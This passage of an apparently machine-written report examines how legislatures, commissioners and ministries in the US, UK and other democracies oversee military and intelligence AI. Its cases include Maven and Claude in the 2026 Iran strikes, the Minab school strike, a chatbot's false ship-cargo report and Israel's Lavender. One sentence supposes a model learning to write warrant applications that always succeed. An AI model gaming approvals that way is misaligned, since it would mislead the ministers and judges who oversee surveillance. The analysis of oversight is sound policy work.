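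These were brief remarks to a reporter near the start of a war, and classified briefings may have followed. Still, the remarks are fairly strong evidence that the committee's two most senior members had not learned through the usual channels how the military was using AI in its largest current operation.

### Outside groups and Senator Warren

Common Cause (2026) and two other campaign groups had already written to the leaders of five committees, including Rogers and Smith, on 26 February 2026, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. The groups asked the leaders to summon Hegseth, obtain the Pentagon's negotiating documents and require regular reports on the AI deployed in classified systems, the policies that govern it and how compliance is ensured.

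The groups could write this letter because the dispute with Anthropic had become public. They wrote that the Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons requires "meaningful human control", but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a more flexible standard. Outsiders are likely to make more mistakes about secret directives, and officials can use such mistakes to dismiss the rest of a complaint.

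On 6 July, Senator Warren sent letters to Pentagon chief Hegseth and the chief executives of seven companies with AI on classified networks, according to MeriTalk. She asked the companies what protected the public from government surveillance and prevented harm to civilians. She wrote that it was "impossible to assess" any safeguards without the full contracts. She requested unclassified answers by 20 July, but it is unclear whether any recipients replied.

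None of the recipients had to reply to Senator Warren. She sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, but one senator cannot compel an answer. Committees can issue subpoenas, but usually only with the majority's support, and her party was in the minority. Her request for unclassified replies would have let her publish them, but it also gave the recipients an easy reason to leave out the most useful details. A committee could ask for the contracts in a classified session and then publish a summary.

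### Six committees and one particular operation

Legislators in other democracies may have even less access to current operations. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six countries to see which could receive notice that the government had authorised an autonomous cyber weapon. They scored each body on five questions:

- Does it have a legal right to classified material?
- Can it compel people to provide evidence?
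- Can it meet in closed session?
- Can it publish findings?
- Does its mandate cover AI or cyber operations?

All of the six except India's defence committee had some legal access to classified material and could meet in secret. The researchers first took this as a sign that most of the bodies were ready to oversee autonomous weapons, then looked at whether each could be told about a particular operation while it was planned or under way. They concluded that only the American intelligence committees might be, and only for covert action.

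| Body | Obstacle to notice, according to Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | None for covert action; military cyber operations follow another route |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | It may consider an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing |
| Australian joint intelligence committee | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
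| French parliamentary intelligence delegation | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions for them |
| German parliamentary control panel | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government may withhold some information |
| Indian defence committee | It has no legal right to classified briefings |

Rules that exclude ongoing operations from legislative oversight can be read as a bargain in which governments agreed to share secrets with legislators, who agreed in return not to second-guess them while operations were in progress. The exclusion is meant to prevent leaks, which can get people killed during an operation. But an AI system may run continuously, so an exclusion meant for an operation of a few weeks could last for years.

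Canada, which was not among the six, has a more limited exclusion. Its committee of parliamentarians may review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides a review would be harmful. The minister must give reasons, and the committee may review the activity once it has ended.

The scores depend heavily on how the researchers read each law. They coded the laws themselves, then had three separate instances of a large language model repeat the coding. The models agreed with one another on 30 of 36 scores but exactly matched the researchers on only 53%, usually giving lower scores. They disagreed most about which bodies could compel evidence. On whether a body could receive notice of a particular operation, all three gave a clear "yes" only to the United States and a "partial" to Germany. The models' agreement is weak confirmation, because instances of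 one model are likely to share the same misunderstandings. Malik and colleagues accept that the models do not replace a second human coder.

Their account of British law is too strict. The Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets the committee consider an operation if the prime minister asks it to, or if it relies only on information that the government volunteers. A British government could therefore notify the committee under existing law, but the committee could not require it to.

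They also understate what the American defence committees receive, writing that one quarterly briefing covers all the Pentagon's offensive cyber activity and contrasting this with the 48-hour notice for operations against particular people. Sections 395 and 396 also require 48-hour notice of sensitive cyber operations and of the use of cyber weapons. A narrower gap remains, since this notice comes after the event and some operations fall below the threshold for it.

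### The 72-hour proposal

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising any offensive cyber system that can start an operation without a person approving each engagement and that might affect civilian infrastructure. In the notice, the government would confirm that officials had established who deployed and commanded the system and had judged whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leave out the underlying intelligence. The public would receive a redacted summary.

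As in Canada, a minister could postpone the body's review only until the operation ended, and would have to give reasons. In the port case, Congress would be notified within three days of the decision to use the agent, rather than two days after the cranes stopped. But if the agent acted within hours of authorisation, the notice could still come too late for Congress to influence anything.

Closed testimony is meant to stop officials from sending an empty form. The oversight body could ask the people who carried out the internal review what they had read, which risks they weighed and who approved the result. Malik and colleagues argue that it is easy to write a misleading summary but hard for several people to keep up a false story under questioning. They call this a "design inference" and know of no direct test of it in secret oversight.

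One case gives the proposal mixed support. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "not wittingly." Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but could not say so in public. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the collection three months later. In a closed session Wyden could have challenged Clapper at once, which supports the proposal. But Clapper apologised and kept his job until 2017, so the consequences of a false answer may be milder for an official than the proposal assumes.

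Questioning reviewers is also a form of police-patrol oversight, which legislators tend to avoid, as Malik and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that a dated notice turns an open-ended search into a limited task. This would help a committee that wants to act, but a busy chair could still file the notice unread.

Malik and colleagues cite three past cyber operations to show the need for a notification law, but these add little support. Only Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and which journalists have attributed to the United States and Israel, came from a democracy. Russia released NotPetya in 2017, and Volt Typhoon was a Chinese campaign against American infrastructure. A notification law would not have made the Russian or Chinese legislature independent. Malik and colleagues say that no congressional committee heard about Stuxnet before its use, but any such briefing would have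 been secret, so the lack of a public account proves little. None of the three operations clearly depended on modern AI. Malik and colleagues describe Volt Typhoon as AI-driven, but the American government's public advisory mainly describes intruders using stolen passwords and tools already on the networks.

The proposal excludes defensive systems, which leaves a loophole because armed forces often describe operations inside foreign networks as defensive. Malik and colleagues point out that a government could also avoid the duty by never making the internal finding that triggers it, and they would close this gap by tying the duty to the authorisation itself. Even then, the rule would not cover a model that ranks targets for a person to approve, or one that searches intercepted messages. Those uses would need a different duty, such as the regular report on all classified deployments that the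 three campaign groups requested in February.

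## Ministers and independent commissioners in parliamentary democracies

Even prompt notice reaches legislators after someone else has made the decision. Britain applies a stronger check, called the double lock, to its most intrusive surveillance powers. A minister normally cannot issue a warrant until a judge approves it, and inspectors from the judge's office may later examine what the agency did. Ministers still have to decide on every application themselves, so this saves them no time, but they get a second opinion from someone who does not work for them and sometimes learn of a problem their own officials missed.

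### Two decisions on one warrant

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 introduced the double lock and, according to the UK Government, replaced three oversight commissioners with a single Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office is known as IPCO. Suppose MI5, the domestic security service, wants to intercept a suspect's messages:

1. MI5 applies to the Home Office, explaining why the interception is necessary and why the intrusion is proportionate.
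2. The home secretary reads the application, which officials have checked, and decides.
3. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, reviews the home secretary's conclusions. The judge may ask for more information before approving or refusing.
4. If the judge refuses, he or she must give written reasons, and the home secretary can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider.
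5. Once a judge has approved the warrant, MI5 can use it, normally for up to six months. A renewal needs both decisions again.

In an emergency, such as an immediate threat to life, the minister can issue the warrant before a judge reviews it. A judge must then be told and may approve or quash it, as IPCO explains.

By law, judicial commissioners must apply the principles that courts use when they review a minister's decision, while taking enough care over privacy. They check that the decision was lawful, but the minister remains responsible for judging whether the intelligence is worth the intrusion.

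Judges probably have more time for each warrant than ministers do. In October 2024 IPCO cut its judicial commissioners from 15 to 13 and their annual commitment from 90 days each to 80, a total of 1,040 days a year. If they spent all of that time on the 6,543 warrant applications they considered in 2024 under the 2016 act, each would review about six a day, with an hour and a quarter for each application. They actually have less time than that, because they also review other kinds of application and help with inspections. Even half an hour would be three times the ten minutes assumed earlier for a home secretary.

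### Ten refusals in 6,543 applications

The latest annual figures, for 2024, show how seldom the judges refuse a warrant.

| Type of warrant | Applications considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 1 |
| Targeted hacking ("equipment interference") | 3,036 | 8 |
| Bulk collection or hacking | 80 | 0 |
| Bulk personal datasets | 159 | 1 |
| Examination of particular people's data from bulk collection | 209 | 0 |
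| Total | 6,543 | 10 |

The judges' other three refusals that year concerned requests to keep material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. Refusals were also few in 2023 and earlier years, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025).

A sceptic would say that judges who refuse one application in about 650 add little. They work from papers that the agency wrote, and nobody appears before them to argue for the suspect. A minister has already approved each application they see, and the law does not call for them to decide for themselves what national security needs.

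Defenders of the lock would reply that agencies learn what judges will accept and drop or rewrite the rest. Some evidence supports this. In its report for 2018, IPCO said it had encouraged agencies to brief the judges well before submitting anything novel or contentious. In 2024 the agencies showed IPCO drafts of applications under new rules for datasets, and IPCO objected to how they had defined the categories. A draft rewritten at this stage does not count as a refusal. Judges have also resisted broad requests. IPCO reported that in 2019 they refused a number of police applications for "thematic" hacking warrants, which cover a group of targets.

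The defenders have the better evidence on unusual warrant applications, but there is much less evidence about routine ones. Even if all 93 of the judges' requests for clarification in 2024 had concerned the warrants in the table, that would be about one request for every 70 warrants. For AI, the early briefings probably matter more than the refusals, because an agency adopting a powerful new model has something new to explain, provided it needs a warrant at all.

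### AI and data the agencies already hold

Most surveillance in Britain does not need a warrant, so it falls outside the double lock, which requires both a minister and a judge to approve warrants. Public bodies obtained 363,656 warrants and authorisations in 2024, of which 95% were for communications data, such as who called whom and when. Ministers do not approve these. MI5 and the other intelligence agencies also obtained authorisations for some kinds of property interference under an older law that does not require a judge's approval.

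Suppose GCHQ has lawfully collected messages under a bulk warrant, and its analysts search them by keyword. GCHQ then installs a language model that reads every message and ranks the senders by how suspicious they seem. The existing warrant may well cover the model because GCHQ has collected nothing new, but the senders might feel that a great deal had changed.

A bulk warrant lists the "operational purposes" for which staff may examine the material, and a narrow list would limit what such a model could look for. But IPCO found that the agencies rely on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. Nobody has applied to modify a purpose. IPCO has been discussing with the government whether the list should be more specific, though it accepts that broad purposes may help agencies respond quickly to a crisis.

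The lock does cover some data an agency already holds. An agency needs a warrant to keep and examine many bulk personal datasets, large collections of records mostly about people of no intelligence interest. It also needs one to pick out and read the messages of a particular person in Britain from its bulk collection. If GCHQ's model led analysts to such a person, they would need a warrant before reading that person's messages, but the model's ranking might not need fresh approval.

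How much this matters depends partly on whether a machine can invade anyone's privacy. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, put this question to 14 people, mostly from government and law enforcement. One government lawyer thought it important that a machine can select data without any person becoming aware of it. A law enforcement lawyer proposed a stricter first test, that a computer should not do what a human would not be allowed to do. Janjeva and colleagues left the question open but recommended that agencies monitor the cumulative effect of automated systems that feed into one another. Three tools might each be proportionate alone but together build a picture of someone's life that no minister or judge has considered.

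A 2024 law made it easier for agencies to keep datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The government's draft code of practice suggested that using the data to build and test machine-learning models could be relevant to whether a dataset qualifies. IPCO agreed that this use was relevant, but warned that it "might actually suggest the contrary", meaning that the dataset does not qualify. Street photographs, for example, may be fairly harmless in an archive but much less so when used to train a facial recognition system.

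### What the commissioner asks about AI

The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, said at a 2025 event that AI "could enable investigations to cover far more individuals than was ever previously possible", according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*. His office published its "scope of interest" in AI in March 2025. The office's main questions are whether AI increases the number of people agencies can investigate, and how it changes the intrusion on targets and bystanders (IPCO, 2025).

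The scope covers tools that analyse data, carry out authorised surveillance or decide what to delete, including AI features inside ordinary office software. It also covers AI that helps staff apply for warrants. The minister and the judge both depend on the application, so if a model learned to write applications that always succeed, a weak case could more easily win approval from both.

IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who advise the commissioner, suggests more detailed questions in its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025). These include who may change a model's settings, how often staff retrain and retest it, whether it produces results too fast for people to inspect, whether its output goes into another model without human intervention, and what staff must report when a result leads to harm. A minister could learn a good deal about a particular deployment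 from the answers. But the aid is neither IPCO's policy nor the legal test of proportionality, so agencies are free to ignore it.

IPCO's account of AI oversight in 2024 describes this framework and IPCO's conversations with agencies, but gives no findings about a particular tool. IPCO promised an update in its report for 2025. In 2024 its inspectors carried out 36 inspections of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, and four inspections of the departments whose ministers grant warrants. Members of the technology panel joined several inspections, including at MI5 and GCHQ.

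IPCO oversees about 600 public bodies, and its budget is not growing with this work. The budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. IPCO has warned that further cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower decisions on communications data.

Leveson can also compel agencies to give him information, and he might use that power on AI as he did in a recent dispute with MI5 over stored data. Under an agreement with the United States, MI5 can obtain messages directly from American companies, some of which hold content going back several years. IPCO thought MI5 gave too little consideration to how much a company might hand over, but MI5 interpreted the agreement differently. Leveson ended the dispute by using his statutory powers to make every agency state the period covered by each request for stored data, and MI5 began to change its procedures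 towards the end of 2024. He could presumably also make agencies state which AI model will process the data and how often it has been wrong.

### When officials withhold the truth

An agency's answers to a commissioner are useful only if they are true. In July 2026 Leveson published an investigation into the case of Agent X, an MI5 informant whom the BBC wanted to identify. MI5's policy is neither to confirm nor to deny that someone is an agent. An officer had departed from that policy when speaking to a BBC journalist, but MI5 told two courts that it had kept to it. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) records that MI5 twice gave IPCO the same false assurance, although some MI5 staff knew it was false and MI5's own file contained evidence that should have prompted questions. Leveson said that "failings of candour undermine the entire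 basis of oversight and accountability".

IPCO's inspectors had done better on another part of the case. In 2022 they found serious failings in how MI5 handled the agent and demanded immediate changes. MI5 made the changes, and later inspections tested them. The inspectors could see poor practice by examining MI5's work, but they relied on MI5's account of what an officer had said in a conversation. Similarly, inspectors of an AI project could find a missing test in its records, but if nobody recorded an error, they may have to rely on an analyst's memory and honesty.

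Ministers sometimes resist inspection themselves. At the Foreign Office in November 2023, inspectors noticed that applications to authorise certain activities overseas cited documents the inspectors had not seen. The foreign secretary, Lord Cameron, refused to release these on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, because he considered them outside IPCO's remit. No public body had refused the commissioner a document before. Leveson formally demanded the documents from Cameron's successor, David Lammy, and received them that September, ten months after the inspection. Because the government had changed, nobody knows whether Cameron would have given way.

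A finding against an agency can also lead to a change in the rules rather than in the agency's conduct. Leveson concluded that MI5 and GCHQ had broken an official code by inviting companies to hand over communications data voluntarily, but he accepted that the agencies could not realistically follow the code exactly. The government dropped the paragraph they had broken from the new code, which took effect in June 2025, but it did so publicly and after a consultation, so Parliament could see what had changed.

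### How the Ministry of Defence decides what ministers see

Most military AI needs no surveillance warrant, so the double lock does not apply to a model that plans supply routes or identifies tanks. The Ministry of Defence governs these systems through an internal directive, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers uses from battlefield command to personnel work, but excludes search engines and common office tools if their outputs pose little risk.

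Staff must rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The part of the ministry that runs the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's two most senior civil servants, or to ministers "by exception". AI that helps to apply force and AI for new or contentious purposes receive special attention but do not automatically go to a minister.

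The rating measures the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. For example, a project team might rate a tool for suggesting targets as critical, then add a rule that an analyst must check every suggestion against a second source. The rating may then fall to moderate, and ministers need not hear of the tool again. But if the analysts are busy and approve most suggestions unread, the actual risk has hardly fallen. The people who judge whether the safeguards will work often also want the project to go ahead.

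The directive does make clear who is responsible. Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its projects have proper checks. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's executive board must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence. If a system presents unacceptable risks, staff must stop using or developing it until they can manage those risks.

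According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), every defence organisation had named an officer to check its AI projects. Ministers therefore have someone to ask about any project, which the Pentagon's half-staffed responsible-AI office could not guarantee. But the officers work inside the organisations they check. An ethics panel with members from universities, industry and civil society reviews draft policies and some real cases, but it can only advise.

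The MOD acknowledges that much of this is unfinished. It describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and was still developing many of the supporting tools when the directive was published. The ministry's scientists presented one of these tools to the ethics panel in September 2024. It starts with a short assessment, and specialists become involved if a project scores medium or higher, according to minutes from the MOD (2024).

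In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems pressed for firmer rules and concluded that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". It asked for a working definition of autonomous weapons, since the government could hardly write a policy on them without one. The government declined in February 2024, arguing that a definition could be counterproductive in such a fast-changing field.

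The directive that followed takes the same approach. It doesn't list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because the MOD believes that compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out ethically but thinks this unlikely. People who want limits fixed before use would disagree, since a ban would settle some cases without any assessment. Under the MOD's approach, ministers depend on hundreds of judgments by their staff, most of which they will never see.

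### Parliament's own committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has members from both houses of Parliament and a legal right to require information from the intelligence agencies. Malik and colleagues note that its remit also includes some other intelligence work, such as that of the National Cyber Force, which conducts offensive cyber operations. However, the committee normally cannot look into current operations.

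That leaves a gap in oversight when British forces use AI in combat. The commissioner oversees surveillance powers, and the ISC oversees intelligence. The House of Commons Defence Committee covers the armed forces but has no statutory right to secret material. If an army headquarters used a model to rank targets during a war, no independent body would clearly have both the job of examining that use and the right to see the evidence.

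The ISC has also complained for years about its own position. Its staff have come under the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees, and it has asked for more money and for independence from that department. In December 2025 it welcomed "first signs of action" on what it called the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit (ISC, 2025). In a short statement to Parliament the same day, *Intelligence and Security Committee Annual Report 2023 to 2025*, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the committee's oversight "independent and important" but did not mention the complaint (Starmer, 2025).

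Between July 2023 and March 2025, the committee published reports on China and on international partnerships, and worked on inquiries into Iran and cloud technologies. The 2024 general election left it without members for several months. The cloud inquiry may touch on AI, since agencies run many models on commercial cloud services, but the committee did not list an inquiry into AI itself. At this pace, it could examine how agencies use AI perhaps once every few years, and the agencies would probably replace their models between reviews.

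### Approval and inspection elsewhere

Other democracies divide approval and inspection differently, and Canada comes closest to the double lock. Its Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve the defence minister's authorisations for the country's signals intelligence agency to collect foreign intelligence. The commissioner's yearly report, such as the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026), goes to the prime minister for submission to Parliament. But the agency's offensive cyber operations need only ministers' agreement, so using an AI agent to attack a foreign network would not require the commissioner's approval. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency could examine the operation afterwards and has a right to see almost everything except cabinet secrets.

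Australia relies more on inspection. The attorney-general approves most warrants for the domestic security service without a judge. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can then enter the agencies' premises, demand documents and question staff under oath. The inspector-general can track an AI model across different uses without waiting for a warrant to expire, but cannot stop the attorney-general from approving a warrant.

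Since 2018, an independent board in the Netherlands has had to approve the minister's permission for the intelligence services to use their most intrusive powers. The two services complained that this was too slow against foreign hackers, who change computers and methods quickly. A temporary law in 2024 therefore replaced some of the board's prior approvals with supervision during the operation by a review committee, the CTIVD. The committee can order the services to stop an operation and destroy the data, and the minister can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Ongoing supervision suits AI better than a single approval because a model may change several times during an operation, but it works only if the reviewers have enough staff and technical skill to keep up.

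## What is known about supervision of AI in war

The Dutch committee can halt a hacking operation under way, but an air campaign leaves much less time to step in. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Commanders respond to concerns about using AI at this pace by saying that a person approves every strike. That person usually works several levels below the secretary of defense, so the approval gives the secretary control only if it is a real check and the secretary finds out when it fails.

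### From detection to strike

Palantir's Maven Smart System puts intelligence, maps and strike planning on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describe roughly how a newly spotted target, such as a missile launcher, passes through it:

1. Maven gathers data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
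2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around a possible target.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. Maven ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target, using factors such as time, distance and fuel.
5. Lawyers review the target and a commander approves it. This is usually a three-star officer, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive.
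6. A user sends the order through Maven and watches the result.

A building that the United States has known about for years already has a numbered entry in a database kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and a particular office is responsible for keeping that entry current. Planners load such entries into Maven, which helps to rank them. People normally look at each entry again in the last day or two before a strike, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They are checking an old record, and will probably miss a mistake in it unless something prompts them to compare new pictures with old ones.

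Maven also uses large language models (Anthropic's Claude at the start of the war) to answer questions in plain English, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. But a commander who reads a summary sees only what the model put in it. Brianna Rosen, a former adviser to the National Security Council, warns that machines shape a decision before it reaches anyone, by determining which information, targets and options people see. AhlulBayt News Agency, an Iranian outlet, reports her argument in *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, its summary of a Newsweek article.

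CSIS thinks Maven can speed up targeting without making the analysis less careful. It cites an Army exercise in which about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison covers only speed and staffing, and the public has no comparable figures on accuracy.

### What is on the record about Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March 2026 that his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets and were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". He said the tools did in seconds what had taken hours or days, but that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. He did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, but the Pentagon's chief AI officer later confirmed that Maven was one of them. Most of the other details come from people who spoke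 anonymously.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| AI helped to sift intelligence and speed up decisions | Cooper, publicly |
| A human makes every final decision to strike | Cooper and Hegseth, publicly |
| Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance | Unnamed people, to the Washington Post |
| Central Command used Claude, which was part of Maven | Unnamed people, to the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post |
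| Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes | Unnamed people involved in a Pentagon investigation, to Bloomberg |

The claim that the U.S. military used Claude in its strikes in the Middle East is well supported, because two newspapers reported it separately and officials have since described moving Maven's work to other models. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), the attack began within hours of President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products. It is less clear what Claude did for any particular target.

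Senior officials knew that their staff were using AI to find targets. Hegseth told senators on 30 April that AI gave the military an advantage in "targeting cycles", as Good Morning America (2026) reported. In March, however, the two leaders of the House committee that oversees the Pentagon had said that they lacked details. Nobody has shown publicly that Hegseth or Cooper knew how often Maven's suggestions were wrong, or how long staff spent checking them.

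If one commander had approved the first 1,000 targets during the 24 hours in which American forces struck them, he would have had about 86 seconds for each. The actual time per target must have been longer, because the United States and Israel had spent thousands of hours preparing their lists and several commanders may have shared the approvals. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the strikes, and three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked.

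### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Within a week, the military's first assessments indicated that the missiles were American.

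The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a military site. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth that staff had kept revalidating it as a legitimate target. If so, people approved the school as a target several times, years before the war and without any need to hurry.

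Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people were to blame, because analysts had missed the changes, which AI might well have caught. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and, for unclear reasons, had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

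These accounts are compatible. Analysts created the error, and no public evidence shows that an AI model mistook the school for a base. But the investigators' account suggests that AI weakened the last checks by shortening the work and leading people to believe that software was doing a job it was not designed for. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it says it has caught some anomalies.

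The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the military's target-development platform contained alerts that some intelligence on Iran was years out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The reports do not name the commanders or say whether the platform was part of Maven. If the account is right, the commanders had been warned and approved the strikes anyway because the administration wanted an overwhelming attack on the first day.

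Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory and might not have caught the mistake, but the teams' job included mapping where civilians were.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab school strike was a war crime. It said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes.

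### What senior officials said

In the first days, President Trump suggested without evidence that Iran might have fired the missiles. Hegseth said the Pentagon was investigating and that American forces never target civilians. In July, Trump told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

At the 30 April hearing, Senator Gillibrand asked Hegseth about strikes on schools and hospitals, and why he had cut the division meant to help avoid them by 90%. Hegseth said that no military worked harder to protect civilians and called this an "ironclad commitment", whatever system it used, The American Bazaar reported. When Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, followed up, Hegseth said the Pentagon had "every resource necessary" and kept humans in the loop when AI was involved, according to PBS.

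Hegseth's answers described intentions and resources but did not indicate how long approvers spent studying each target. General Alexus Grynkewich, the head of European Command, answered a similar question from Gillibrand more directly. He testified that the cuts had not affected his ability to prevent civilian harm because the targeting process already included civilian-harm prevention (Mediaite, *Kirsten Gillibrand Grills U.S. Military Commander*). But he was speaking about his own command and declined to speculate about Iran. In July the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had defunded its civilian-protection work and may have broken the law by doing so, according to *Gillibrand, Colleagues Press Hegseth On Pentagon Gutting Civilian Protection Efforts* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

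A general from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Central Command kept the report and let only a handful of officers see the details, so commanders who were still bombing Iran could not learn from it. Cohen's sources also said that nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth review of the strike. An American official said that the independent investigation replaced that review, and that the case needed more time because the failures went back years.

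The DIA had reason to be careful, because its 2025 assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. An official who punishes unwelcome assessments will probably receive fewer of them, so approvals by lower-ranking officials will look more reliable than they are.

By October, Hegseth's advisers were telling staff that the report would not come out before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A clause in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of its completion. The clause would have little effect as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on. The findings were still unpublished in early December.

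### A ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

Further checking did stop another mistake that spring. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship before officials re-examined the report and found out how the analyst had produced it. The Tribune's *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US-China military confrontation* cites a CNN report based on several unnamed sources, one of whom said the error "almost started a war".

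The officials had one operation to consider and an obvious reason to be careful, while a targeting cell handling 340 strikes a day has neither advantage. The standard format also made a chatbot's guess look just like an analyst's finding, which hid the most useful warning sign. An approver who knows that a model wrote the report can at least ask to see the original intercepts.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

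The best-known claim about hurried approval comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published their accounts of a system called Lavender. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked about 37,000. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, and others said the main check was whether the target was a man.

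According to the same accounts, officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct before the army allowed wide use of the list. If that rate held for all 37,000, around 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The errors the officers described included listing policemen, rescue workers and men with the same nickname as a fighter. Checking the target's sex would not catch these errors, though it would catch a woman listed by mistake.

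A second Israeli system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day, whereas officers had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine every target independently. The two sides disagree mainly about whether analysts followed that rule. The 20-second figure comes from one person's memory of the first weeks of a war, and other units may have taken longer. The military could answer the claim by publishing its records of review times and rejected targets, but it does not appear to have done so.

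Later reporting describes both AI errors and a check that caught one. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) links inaccurate AI-generated intelligence to Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. In February 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the AP news agency about a spreadsheet labelled "finals" that a system had treated as evidence against several people. The officer opened the file, which takes longer than checking whether a target is male, and found that it was a list of pupils taking school exams.

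### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer that alerted them to problems. Students with the computer noticed only 59% of the problems it missed, although their instruments showed them, while students without it noticed 97% of the same problems. Central Command's staff may have made the same kind of mistake if they took the lack of a warning from Maven about the school as a sign that the intelligence was current.

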